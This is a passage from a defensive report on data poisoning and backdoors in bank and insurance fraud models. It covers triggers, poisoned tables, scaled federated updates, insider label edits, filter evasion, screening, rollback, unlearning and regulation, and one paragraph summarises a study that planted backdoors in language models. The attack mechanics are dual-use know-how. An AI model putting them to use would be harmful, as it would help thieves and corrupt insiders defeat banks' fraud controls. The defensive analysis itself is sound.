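Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, planted backdoors in neural networks that classify bank customers from their card purchases. Each customer's purchase history was a chronological list of merchant categories. The networks predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married.

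In the basic attack, the researchers added a rare merchant category to the end of 10% of the training histories and mislabeled those histories. The network then associates that category with the attacker's chosen answer. To use the backdoor, a customer only has to buy something from such a merchant. But this training also changes the network's other answers, so a bank may become suspicious if it compares the network with a clean one.

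Ermilova and colleagues tried two ways of hiding the change. In the first, they copied a clean network and altered only the numbers that represent two rare categories, 128 for each. A history without those categories gets exactly the same answer from both networks. In the second, they built a network with three output parts. One detects the trigger, another gives the attacker's answers when the trigger is detected, and the third gives normal answers otherwise.

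The table gives results for a transformer. "Success" is the share of triggered histories given the attacker's answer, which was always the wrong one. For the three-part network, success is measured on the part that gives the attacker's answers.

| | Leaving the bank | Age group | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer histories | 3,890 | 29,862 | 721,580 |
| Normal accuracy, clean network | 64.1% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
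| Normal accuracy, altered categories | 64.1% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| Success, altered categories | 66.8% | 65.0% | 84.4% |
| Normal accuracy, three-part network | 64.1% | 62.4% | 64.1% |
| Success, three-part network | 98.9% | 94.8% | 99.9% |

(The three-part network's normal accuracy is identical for leaving and marital status, down to the margin of error, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.)

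The clean transformer was wrong about 36% to 37% of the time, so a trigger with no effect would seem to succeed that often. By that standard, altering two categories worked well only for marital status, where all four types of network gave the attacker's answer in 82% to 86% of cases. For customers leaving the bank, one network gave the attacker's answer in only 41% of cases, barely above its ordinary error rate. The three-part network was far more reliable, and its detector was right in 98.8% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the dataset.

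It was less well hidden, though, because it gave the same answer as a separately trained clean network for only 81%, 71% and 89% of customers on the three tasks. A bank that checked only the accuracy would notice almost nothing, but one that compared individual decisions would find that 11% to 29% of them differed. Even then, the bank couldn't be sure of the cause, because two clean networks trained separately also disagree about some customers.

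Both methods require control of the model as well as the data, so they suit a supplier or an engineer better than a customer. Anyone who inspected the three-part network would see the extra components. Comparing the model with the original file would reveal the altered numbers, but a bank that bought the model already poisoned would not have the original file.

None of the tasks was fraud detection, and the clean networks were weak, so a trigger had little evidence to override. Still, the trigger would be convenient for a thief, because one or two purchases in a rare category were enough, compared with four or five in a popular one. On one dataset, however, the trigger worked on an LSTM only at the very end of the customer's history, so the next ordinary purchase would have cancelled it.

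### Backdoors in tables and boosted trees

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) tested backdoors in models that learn from tables, using XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, and three neural networks.

In this attack, the attacker has the training table but doesn't know which model the victim will use. The attacker trains a neural network on the table and searches for one set of adjustments that pushes almost any record towards the desired answer. The adjustments might raise one field slightly, lower another and change a category. The attacker applies them to a small share of the rows, changes those rows' labels to the desired answer and passes the table on. Later, a record with the same adjustments triggers the backdoor in the victim's model.

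On US census data, altering about 260 of 26,000 training rows made XGBoost give the attacker's answer for 99.1% of triggered records with one target label and 98.5% with the other. Its accuracy on normal records stayed at about 85%. A careful search for trigger values was hardly necessary against XGBoost, since a trigger made of randomly chosen values succeeded 99.98% of the time with twice as many altered rows.

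The results on the ULB card data look equally dramatic, but only one is convincing. When the target was "legitimate", XGBoost accepted 99.87% of the triggered payments, but a model with no backdoor could score nearly the same because 99.83% of all payments in that dataset are legitimate. The convincing result is for the opposite target, where 99.93% of triggered payments were classified as fraud. That attack would help someone who wanted a bank to block honest customers, but not a thief. It would also be easy to notice, because altering 1% of the table adds about 2,800 false fraud labels to 492 real ones and raises the recorded fraud rate from 0.17% to about 1.2%.

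Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned tables to Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning service. The backdoor worked in at least about 97% of cases on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning. But the attacker could change any field, including the ULB dataset's unnamed mixtures of original fields, which no cardholder can set directly.

An attack tested under realistic limits was much less successful. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, most of them at the German insurer Debeka, attacked boosted trees and a neural network that screened car-insurance claims for fraud. They imagined a dishonest broker or a compromised local branch that submits claims with a chosen pattern, such as a particular make of car and type of policy, and gets them into the training data labelled as legitimate. The training set had 12,335 claims, about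 6% of them fraudulent.

In most cases, the model accepted an exact copy of the planted claim only after at least 200 identical claims had been added. The most effective pattern included a spelling of "Mercedes" that occurred only three times in the training set. With this pattern, the neural network accepted the planted claim after 40 copies, but needed more than 200 to accept other claims with the same pattern. The boosted trees needed still more. When the researchers varied the remaining details to make the copies less obvious, none of the patterns worked on the trees, even with 1,000 added claims. Precision and recall stayed constant throughout, so the insurer would not have detected the poisoning from either.

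The training settings probably explain this. In the boosted trees, each fraud counted as much as about 60 legitimate claims, so a group with five frauds would need some 300 legitimate-looking claims to outweigh them. The same setting also led the model to flag 44% of honest claims in the test set, and few insurers could investigate that many. The backdoor worked much more easily in a version with far more branches and much smaller minimum groups, although Kühlem and colleagues changed several settings at once.

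They also attacked models that predict the cost of a person's health-insurance claims. Adding a single record roughly halved the predicted cost for an identical person, and adding a few made the pattern work for other people too. The number of records an attacker needs therefore varies widely, even between two tables from the same industry.

### Bought-in data and pretrained models

A bank with few confirmed frauds has good reason to buy records of others, and the purchased records can easily dominate what its model learns. If a bank has 600 fraud records and buys 5,000, nearly nine-tenths of its fraud examples come from the seller. The bank can't phone the customers behind the purchased records, so it has to trust the labels. An honest seller may still pass on false data, as the credit bureaus did with the invented borrowers in New Jersey.

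A dishonest seller could also leave out every example of one type of fraud. The table would then contain no false records, so the bank could find the gap only by comparing the table with frauds from another source.

A backdoor in a purchased pretrained model may survive further training on the bank's own fraud data. This training mainly adjusts the numbers that represent merchant categories in the bank's records, so a planted category that never appears there may keep its original numbers. The bank usually adds a new output layer, which might stop the backdoor from working, but Ermilova and colleagues didn't test this.

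In the best-known study of poisoned pretraining, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in language models of several sizes. The larger models were trained on much more text, so the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the data. This agrees with the earlier formula for a group of payments, which doesn't depend on the size of the whole table.

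But it doesn't follow that 250 false payments would plant a backdoor in a fraud model. Someone writing a web page can invent a phrase that appears nowhere else, so no honest text contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas most values in a payment record also occur in thousands of honest payments. The planted documents taught the models to produce nonsense after a trigger phrase, while a fraudster has to override specific signs of fraud and get the right label onto each record. The insurance experiments also suggest that no single number applies to tabular data, since a few records were enough for health costs and 1,000 weren't enough for some of the fraud patterns.

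### Federated learning and the scaled-up update

*Federated learning* lets several banks train one model without sharing their customers' records. A coordinator sends every bank the same model. Each bank trains its copy on its own payments for a short time and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers, called an *update*. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and sends out the new version. The banks and the coordinator repeat this for dozens of rounds.

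Shared training lets each bank benefit from frauds that other banks have seen. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), a model trained this way beat every bank's own model, although the banks had different fraud rates. The study didn't include an attacker.

Suppose four banks train a model in which one number controls how suspicious a new beneficiary is. Three honest banks want to raise it by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. The fourth bank, or a criminal who has broken into its systems, wants to lower it by 0.20, so it sends −1.10. The average is

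(0.08 + 0.10 + 0.12 − 1.10) / 4 = −0.20.

With *K* banks, an attacker can make the average update exactly *a* by sending *K* × *a* minus the sum of the honest updates. It doesn't need to know that sum precisely, since a rough guess based on its own data is usually enough. Many systems also give more weight to banks with more records, so the attacker could exaggerate the size of its dataset.

According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), plain averaging is the only rule for combining updates that federated applications use in practice, and a single malicious participant can destroy the shared model with a very large update. A careful attacker would instead use a large update to plant a backdoor, which makes the shared model err on a few chosen payments while its overall accuracy remains good. The most straightforward way to do this, according to the survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated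 Learning Life Cycle* (2024), is to scale up an update that contains the backdoor.

The coordinator could easily spot −1.10 among numbers close to 0.10. But updates can reveal information about customers, so banks may encrypt them so that the coordinator sees only the total and can't tell which bank sent the outlier. Attackers can also avoid sending outliers. In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues list attacks that push the model slightly in the same direction every round, and others that imitate the statistical pattern of honest updates.

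### Median and trimmed averages

A more robust coordinator can use the *median*, the middle value, or a *trimmed mean*. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences in federated learning, defines both as treating each number in the model separately. For a trimmed mean, the coordinator sorts the banks' values, discards a fixed share at each end and averages the rest. In the example, discarding −1.10 and 0.12 leaves 0.08 and 0.10, which average 0.09. The median of four values is the average of the middle two, which is also 0.09. Both results would stay the same if the false update were a thousand times larger.

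Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, tested a trimmed mean on artificial data meant to resemble fraud detection. Five of the 20 simulated institutions were malicious. They trained honestly, then reversed the sign of their updates and doubled them. For each number in the updates, the coordinator discarded the six highest and six lowest values and averaged the rest.

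| Situation | Way of combining updates | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Plain average | 0.722 |
| 25% malicious | Plain average | 0.030 |
| 25% malicious | Trimmed mean | 0.393 |
| 25% malicious | Trimmed mean, with privacy noise | 0.119 |

Under attack, the model trained with plain averaging was still 67.7% accurate, but it found almost none of the rare cases. Trimming recovered about half of the original score. The last row shows the results when random noise is added to every update to protect customers' data. The noise spreads out the honest values, so trimming separates them less well from the false ones. A group of banks may therefore have to give up some protection against poisoning to get more privacy.

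A simple calculation helps explain how the damage depends on the malicious share, f. If all institutions had the same data, the average would be

(1 − f) − 2f = 1 − 3f

times the honest update. At 25% malicious, the model would still move in the right direction, at a quarter of the normal pace. At 35%, the result is negative and the model learns the opposite of what it should. Nayak measured an accuracy of only 32% at that point. The collapse at 25% is worse than the formula suggests, probably in part because the institutions had different data. Trimming fails once the malicious institutions outnumber the values discarded at one end, because at least one false value then remains.

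These figures are a rough guide at best. The data were artificial, and about 30% of the cases belonged to the rare class. Five of the 20 members were colluding, but one compromised member is more plausible in a group of regulated banks.

Differences between banks can make robust rules discard useful updates, even when only one member is malicious. Suppose a new scam has so far hit only one of three honest banks. That bank's update would raise the number for new beneficiaries by 0.60, while the other two would raise it by 0.02 and 0.05. The attacker sends an innocent-looking 0.00. The plain average is about 0.17, but the median and the trimmed mean are both 0.035, so the robust rules discard the update from the only bank that has learned about the scam. The result would be similar without an attacker, since the median of the three honest values is 0.05.

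Tests in *ProDiGy* (2025) illustrate the problem, though not on fraud. Malicious participants reverse the average of the honest updates, then multiply it by 100 in the large attack and by 0.1 in the small one. The coordinator blends each update with the ones most similar to it before applying the median or trimming. The table gives the accuracy. A completely ruined model scores 10%, which suggests ten equally common classes.

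| Data and attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data, large attack | 10.0% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Similar data, small attack | 75.1% | 72.3% | 72.2% |
| Different data, no attack | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Different data, large attack | 10.0% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| Different data, small attack | 54.1% | 23.4% | 9.9% |

The robust rules work very well against the large attack, but they do far worse than the plain average against the small one when participants have different data. The false updates are close to zero, so they fall in the middle of the widely scattered honest ones, and trimming removes honest values instead. The damage can be less severe under other training settings, where the median scored 59% in the same kind of attack, compared with 77% without one. Because banks differ in their customers and fraud, a coordinator should test a robust rule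 on data split as unevenly as the members' own.

Banks can also pool decision trees instead of averaging updates. In *BRFID* (2026), three participants each contributed trees to a shared forest that detected intrusions into computer networks. One of them flipped 60% of its labels. The shared forest stayed stable because trees from the honest participants outnumbered the attacker's two to one, and a participant can't give a tree extra weight the way it can scale up an update. The accuracy of the attacker's trees fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, so a coordinator with trustworthy test data could have identified them. This was a single run. An attacker who flipped only the labels of one rare type of fraud would be much harder to spot.

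### Employees who can change labels or rules

An employee who edits labels does not need a surrogate model or planted payments. In the earlier example of a group of 1,000 payments, changing 20 fraud labels was enough to stop the model from blocking the group.

A bank could easily miss 20 false verdicts. In the first worked example, 13.8% of alerts were frauds, so an investigator who closes 2,000 alerts a year would confirm about 276 on average. That number could vary by 30 in either direction by chance, so wrongly clearing 20 frauds would not make an investigator's record unusual. Later complaints from customers would expose some of the false verdicts, but money-laundering transfers often have no victim at the bank to complain.

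Changes to alert rules can also poison the training data. Suppose an analyst exempts an account from alerts on the pretext that it belongs to a trusted supplier. Over three months, 300 stolen payments go to that account, and no investigator looks at them. Unless the victims report them, the bank labels them as legitimate in its training data. Deleting the exemption later does not correct those labels.

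Engineers can do even more damage. Tajalli and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering the finished model, or by changing the training program so that it adds the trigger to some records as it loads them. Changing the training program leaves the stored table clean, so even a perfect audit of the table would find nothing.

There seems to be no public case of an employee changing fraud labels to mislead a model. Such cases could stay hidden, because a bank that catches a corrupt investigator would probably treat it as theft or bribery and never examine the effect on its model. But an investigator who takes bribes can release a held payment, which brings in money the same day, while false labels bring in nothing until the model is next retrained. False labels from insiders are therefore more likely to be a side effect of ordinary corruption than a planned attack on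 the model.

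## Screening training data and recovering from contamination

A bank can't check every past payment by hand, but it can control which records enter its training data, when they enter and who may change them. The table shows the stages from a record's arrival to its use in training a model.

| Step | What it stops | What gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed source | Impostors, and changes made after the supplier sent the data | False records from the supplier itself | Suppliers must manage secret keys |
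| Restricted label rights | Secret edits by staff or intruders | A false first verdict by an investigator | Slower corrections |
| Waiting period | Thefts that victims report late | Thefts that nobody reports, and harmless payments that a fraudster plants | An older model |
| Screening | Records that stand out from trusted ones | Records that imitate ordinary payments | Staff time, and the loss of rare genuine cases |
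| Versioned training set | No attack, but it makes recovery possible | Everything the earlier steps missed | Storage, and more copies of customers' data to protect |

### Signatures and label permissions

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one label in the file changes the code, so a bank that saves the code on delivery can check later whether anyone has altered the file. An intruder might replace the saved code too, so the supplier signs the code with a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid signature for an altered file.

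Hashes and signatures help establish *provenance*, the record of where data came from and who changed them. *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends keeping this record in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. It also recommends that anyone who revises the data sign the new version. The US National Security Agency wrote this guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and security agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain.

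A signature proves who sent a record, but the record may still be false. The sham companies in New Jersey could have signed every invented credit history they sent. The guidance also suggests that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised records. An honest supplier could sign that certificate for poisoned data because it hasn't discovered the poisoning.

Label permissions are meant to prevent tampering by insiders. In the earlier example, an employee changed 20 fraud labels, which kept the model from blocking a group of payments. If every change needs a second person's approval, the employee has to deceive or recruit a colleague. At five minutes each, approving 2,000 corrections a month would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job.

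This control doesn't catch an investigator who wrongly clears a fraud, because the false verdict is the original label. The bank could have a colleague recheck a random tenth of all verdicts. If an investigator gives 20 false verdicts, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A colleague who rechecks a false verdict still has to recognise the fraud, which is difficult with scams in which the customer sent the money.

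The training program needs the same protection, because an engineer who can edit it doesn't need to touch the labels.

### How long to wait for labels

A bank that waits a few weeks before training on new records gives victims time to report thefts. Suppose 10% of victims never report and each of the others has a 5% chance per day of reporting. Suppose also that the bank retrains its model every two weeks. The last column gives the age of the newest training record just before the next retraining.

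| Waiting period | Thefts still labelled legitimate | Age of newest record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 days |
| 14 days | 54% | 28 days |
| 30 days | 29% | 44 days |
| 60 days | 14% | 74 days |
| 90 days | 11% | 104 days |

Most false labels come to light in the first month of waiting, but waiting a third month exposes only another three percentage points and makes the model a month older. The best wait depends on the type of fraud. A short wait may be enough for stolen cards, since the card system that Nguyen and colleagues studied blocked most compromised cards within ten days. Scams that victims are slow to recognise need a longer wait.

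Waiting does not help against the fraudster who sends 700 harmless payments between their own accounts, because those payments have no victim and their labels are correct.

As a compromise, the bank could add confirmed frauds immediately and hold back only the records labelled legitimate. But the newest weeks in the table would then contain only frauds. If the bank had released a new version of its app in those weeks, that version would appear only in fraudulent payments, and the model could learn to treat it as a sign of fraud. Adding a random sample of recent payments that appear legitimate would reduce this problem but introduce a few false labels. Adding frauds immediately also lets in false disputes, such as those meant to get a shop's customers blocked.

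The waiting period protects only the training table, since accepted thefts still enter customers' payment histories straight away.

### How the main filters work

Researchers have proposed many ways to find poisoned records. For image data alone, Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 poisoning defences of all kinds into six groups.

One approach compares new records with trusted ones. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) start with a set of records that someone has checked and split it by label. For each label, they measure how far the trusted records lie from their neighbours and choose a cut-off, such as the 99th percentile of those distances. They then discard any new record that lies farther than the cut-off from trusted records with the same label.

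Suppose a bank puts all its features on a common scale and sets a cut-off distance of 2 for payments labelled legitimate. A new payment with that label differs from the nearest trusted one by 2 units in amount and 1.5 units in time of day. Its distance is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, which is above the cut-off, so the bank discards it.

Paudice and colleagues tested the filter on simple linear models that recognised spam or told handwritten 1s from 7s. The "optimised" attack searches for the most damaging records. The table gives error rates on test data, with one poisoned training record for every five clean ones.

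| Data and attack | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, optimised | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Digits, optimised | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Spam, labels flipped at random | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The optimised attack placed its records far from the genuine ones to give them more influence, which also made them easy to find. The records with flipped labels were real emails, so they looked more normal, and the filter removed less than half of the damage they caused.

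These tests favored the filter. Paudice and colleagues describe the trusted set as a small fraction of the data, but in their experiments it was as large as the training set (200 emails or 800 digits). A bank with that many checked records could train on them directly.

Another filter rejects records that make the model worse. Paudice and colleagues report that the researchers who attacked spam filters in 2008 also proposed this defence. A bank would train the model with and without a new record, test both versions on trusted data, and discard the record if including it increased errors. At one minute per retraining, however, screening 500,000 new records would take 347 days on one machine.

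The filter can also miss an attack that relies on many planted payments. In the earlier example, 50 frauds among 1,000 payments gave a fraud rate of 5%, and the model blocked groups above 3%. The first 666 planted payments each lower the rate slightly but change no decision, so the filter accepts them all. Only the 667th unblocks the group, and even that one may pass if the bank counts every error equally, because unblocking the group improves overall accuracy. To catch the attack, the bank would have to test whole batches and give missed frauds more weight. It would also need enough frauds in its trusted set to notice the change. At the fraud rate of European card payments, a trusted set of 100,000 payments contains only about 15 frauds.

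A bank can also look for labels that differ from a model's predictions, as tools such as CleanLab do. It uses cross-validation so that the model doesn't predict labels for records it was trained on. The bank divides the data into five parts, trains the model on four and predicts the labels in the fifth, then repeats this until every record has a prediction. If a payment is labelled legitimate but has a predicted fraud probability of 0.95, the bank flags the label as suspect.

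The bank should review these suspect records before deleting them. In the first worked example, the model raised false alarms on 9,980 honest payments. Deleting all of those payments would remove the examples that could teach the next model to tell unusual honest payments from fraud, and false alarms would probably rise.

Planted records can distort this method's results too. If 700 planted payments are spread across all five parts, each model trains on about 560 of them and learns that such payments are safe. The genuine frauds in the group then look even more like labelling mistakes.

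A bank that knows where its records came from can avoid this by keeping all the records from one source in the same part. The model that judges them is then trained only on other sources, in which 5% of such payments are frauds. No single planted payment looks suspicious, since 95% of similar payments are legitimate. But a batch of 700 should contain about 35 frauds, and the chance of finding none is 0.95⁷⁰⁰, which is practically zero. There may be an innocent explanation, such as better customers or labels that haven't matured, but the bank now knows which batch to ask the supplier about. This check doesn't work if the attacker used hundreds of unrelated accounts, because the planted payments then don't form a batch that the bank can identify.

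### Unusual frauds and ordinary-looking thefts

The distance filter finds unusual records, and many unusual records are genuine.

| Record | Label | Filter's decision | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported theft of €21,000 | Legitimate | Discard | Good, because the label was false |
| Customer's deposit of €21,000 on a flat | Legitimate | Discard | More false alarms on large honest payments |
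| First cases of a new scam | Fraud | Discard | The model doesn't learn about the scam |
| Theft that imitates the customer's usual payments | Legitimate | Keep | The false label does its harm |

The third case is especially harmful because frauds are rare. In a table of 10 million card payments with 1,500 frauds, a filter that discards the most unusual 5% of each class removes about 75 frauds, which are likely to include the first cases of a new scam. A bank can exempt confirmed frauds from automatic deletion and have someone check the unusual ones instead.

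The fourth case is harder to solve because the features that help a theft get past the fraud model also help its record get past a filter. The thief in the Italian simulations chose payments that resembled each victim's habits. In the earlier example of a rising limit, the first theft was 2.75 standard deviations above the customer's mean, so its record would pass a filter set at three standard deviations.

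### Attacks designed to pass the filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to get past five filters, including filters based on a record's distance from its class average, its distance from its nearest neighbours, and how badly it fits the model. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. Adding poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

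An attacker can evade a filter for isolated records by placing poisoned records close together, so that each has other poisoned records as near neighbours. Koh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two different records, copied many times, can do as much damage to some simple models as a widely spread set. The attacker can add a little random variation so that the copies aren't identical. An attacker can also search for damaging records only among those that lie within the filters' limits.

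The success of these attacks varied. One of the three barely affected a model that told 1s from 7s, because those digits are easy to separate and the filters left little room for harmful records. The attacker also had the advantages of knowing the clean training data, the training method and the test cases, and of attacking linear models, which are simpler than boosted trees. In a table of 10 million payments, 3% would be 300,000 records, far more than most fraudsters could plant, though a data supplier perhaps could.

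Their filters also learned what was normal from the poisoned data, without any trusted records. The clustering trick would work less well against the filter of Paudice and colleagues, because poisoned records can't serve as trusted neighbours for one another. But trusted records don't help when the attacker stays within the normal range.

A bank could search for tight clusters of records instead. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) describes a filter for an attack that places poisoned records close together, near the average of the class it targets. The filter removes a record if its average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small. On two image datasets, it found every poisoned record and removed no clean ones.

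That filter targets one known attack, and it would work less well on payment data, because thousands of customers pay the same €9.99 subscription every month and their payments also form tight clusters. A bank that discarded both isolated and clustered records would lose many legitimate payments of each kind.

### Checking a model after release

Some poisoned records will get past every filter, so the bank also needs to monitor the trained model. One check is to keep an earlier model unchanged and run it on the same payments as the new one. The bank acts only on the new model's decisions but records where the two disagree.

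Suppose poisoning stops the new model from blocking a group of 1,000 payments that the earlier model still blocks. Among 10 million payments, that is only 0.01% of the total, and the models' decisions might differ on another 50,000 for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as changes in customers' habits. The bank therefore has to compare decisions within small groups, for example by country, time of day and type of beneficiary. A sudden change from blocking everything to blocking nothing would then be obvious.

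The earlier model is useful for comparison only if the bank trained it before the attack. It also becomes outdated, so the bank can't keep it forever. If the bank replaces it every month, a patient attacker could shift the decisions slightly each month without causing a large disagreement between the models. Keeping several old models of different ages makes this harder, though the bank has to run them all.

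The bank can also test each new model on a protected set of payments with carefully checked labels. The people who train the model shouldn't be able to edit this set, and new labels should pass a separate review before they are added, so that one false verdict can't corrupt both the training data and the test.

This check is less reliable for types of fraud with few examples in the protected set. Suppose the bank's models normally catch 80% of a certain type of fraud and the set contains ten examples of it. A sound model would catch four or fewer only about 0.6% of the time, so a result that low is a strong warning. With only three examples, a sound model would catch one or none about 10% of the time, so that result is a weaker warning. The check also gets easier to pass if engineers keep adjusting models until they score well on it, so the bank has to add new cases regularly.

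Neither check will reveal a backdoor unless the payments contain its trigger. The comparison with an old model may catch the backdoor when the thief first uses it, but the theft will already have begun.

### Rollback and retraining

When a bank discovers contamination, the fastest remedy is to restore a model from before the contamination began. For example, if the bank finds on 20 June that a supplier has sent false labels since 1 March, it can restore its last February model within minutes, provided it has kept the model, the thresholds and the code that computes the features. If the contamination also affected customers' histories, the bank has to correct those too, or the old model will receive bad inputs.

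The restored model won't have learned from any fraud since February, but this may hurt its performance less than expected. In Amekoe and colleagues' study of new beneficiary accounts, boosted trees trained once and left unchanged for eight months scored on average 15% below the best regularly retrained ones. The gap could be much larger at another bank or after a sudden change in fraud.

The bank can then retrain on the current table without the suspect source, if each record's provenance shows its source. If the bank bought 5,000 fraud records to add to its own 600, removing the supplier's records leaves it with only 600. It may have to choose between a contaminated model and one trained on few frauds. A versioned training set at least lets the bank build both models and compare them on the protected test set.

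Retraining may fail if the bank finds only some of the poisoned records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated records did not remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns the same trigger from the poisoned records that remain.

The result is more hopeful in the simple payment example. If the bank finds and removes 560 of the 700 planted payments, 140 remain. The group's fraud rate is then 50 / 1,140 = 4.4%, and the model blocks the group again. The results probably differ because the group's 50 fraud labels contradict the planted records, while almost no honest record contradicts a backdoor.

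The bank also has to rescore the payments that the contaminated model approved, since any unreported thefts among them would contaminate the next model.

### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Much of the research is about privacy, since people can ask companies to delete their data. A bank could in principle use the same methods to remove the influence of poisoned records.

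Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on two neural networks, one that classified images and one that classified film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned records, which a real bank would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computing time used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison.

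The table shows results for an attack that used 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of the training data, to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy. With ten classes, random guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poisoned images | 89.2% |
| Trained further on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" network from the poisoned one | 84.2% |
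| Only the last layers trained further | 63.8% |
| Last layers reset and retrained | 43.3% |
| Training steps for the poisoned images reversed | 10.0% |

Further training on clean images repaired most of this damage, but it typically failed against targeted attacks, which made the network misclassify particular images. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest it failed because poisoned records change a model more than ordinary ones do, which takes more computation to undo, and because they change it in directions that clean records hardly affect. A backdoor tied to a rare merchant category could survive further training on honest payments for the same reason.

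A common test of unlearning can miss these failures. It checks whether an outsider can still tell that a record was in the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead added known random noise to some records before training and looked for traces of that noise in the model afterwards. Most methods seemed successful on the common test, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the records.

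Other studies also report mixed results. None of the methods in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) completely removed the effect of flipped labels, though some reduced it. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method no longer maintained the model's accuracy when the number of flipped labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Researchers have made more progress on cases where only some of the poisoned records have been identified. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens the parts of a network that depend most on the identified records. SSD removed one kind of backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster improved on SSD and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

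An attacker can also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned records designed to slow certain unlearning methods when someone asks for the records to be deleted, so that the methods lose their speed advantage over retraining.

Most banks can avoid these problems by retraining their ordinary fraud models, because boosted trees usually take little compute to train. Unlearning would be more useful for very large pretrained models, such as Revolut's, but the experiments on images and text give banks little reason to rely on it for those models yet.

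### Official guidance and the law

The NSA's May 2025 guidance is advisory, and CISA "encouraged" government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). Its most relevant advice for fraud models is that organisations should verify and validate a system each time they add new data or user feedback, and protect those additions as carefully as the original training data. A bank that retrains every two weeks would therefore repeat the checks every two weeks.

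A bank should keep suspicious records apart from the training table until someone has examined them. The NSA guidance advises organisations not to store suspicious data after checking a dataset, but a bank that followed this literally would throw away evidence of fraud and examples its model needs.

For AI systems it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act requires checks on the quality of training data and, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Annex III classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The creditworthiness category therefore doesn't bring a system used only to detect payment fraud under the Act's explicit requirement on data poisoning.

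According to Recital 58, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, credit scoring is included because such systems determine people's access to money and essential services and can discriminate against them. The recital's exception refers to fraud systems "provided for by Union law", which seems narrower than the wording in Annex III. A recital helps to interpret the Act but can't override its articles and annexes.

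The boundary is less clear when one system does several jobs. According to the legal commentary in Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exempt a system only if fraud detection is its main intended use. Anti-money-laundering systems also normally fall outside the high-risk list, unless they are functionally linked to credit assessment and also intended for it. A bank couldn't rely on the exemption for a model designed mainly to set credit limits, even if it also used the model's score to spot false applications.

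Insurers can make less use of the exclusion. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* points out that it doesn't cover systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Adding fraud detection to such a system leaves it high-risk, unless the fraud component is really a separate system with its own purpose. A system used only to manage claims is not in the high-risk category. These readings are based on draft guidelines, so the final version may differ.

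Financial rules apply whether or not a model is high-risk under the AI Act. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, payment firms and insurers to protect the integrity of their data, limit access to what each job needs, control changes to their systems and keep backups they can restore. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and covers banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. The regulator expects these banks to show that a model's data suit its purpose and to have people independent of the developers validate the model. The FCA's fine for Metro Bank's faulty data feed was also based on general requirements for a firm's controls, not on a rule specific to machine learning.

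## Training methods that limit the effect of poisoned records

Some false records look so ordinary that no filter will find them, but a bank can train its model in ways that reduce the harm they do. One method trains the model in advance to recognise thefts that imitate the customer, and researchers have tried it on real bank transfers. Other methods offer *certified robustness*, a proof that a prediction can't change if an attacker alters at most a stated number of training records. Published tests of these other methods use images and text rather than payments.

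### Artificial frauds made from real payments

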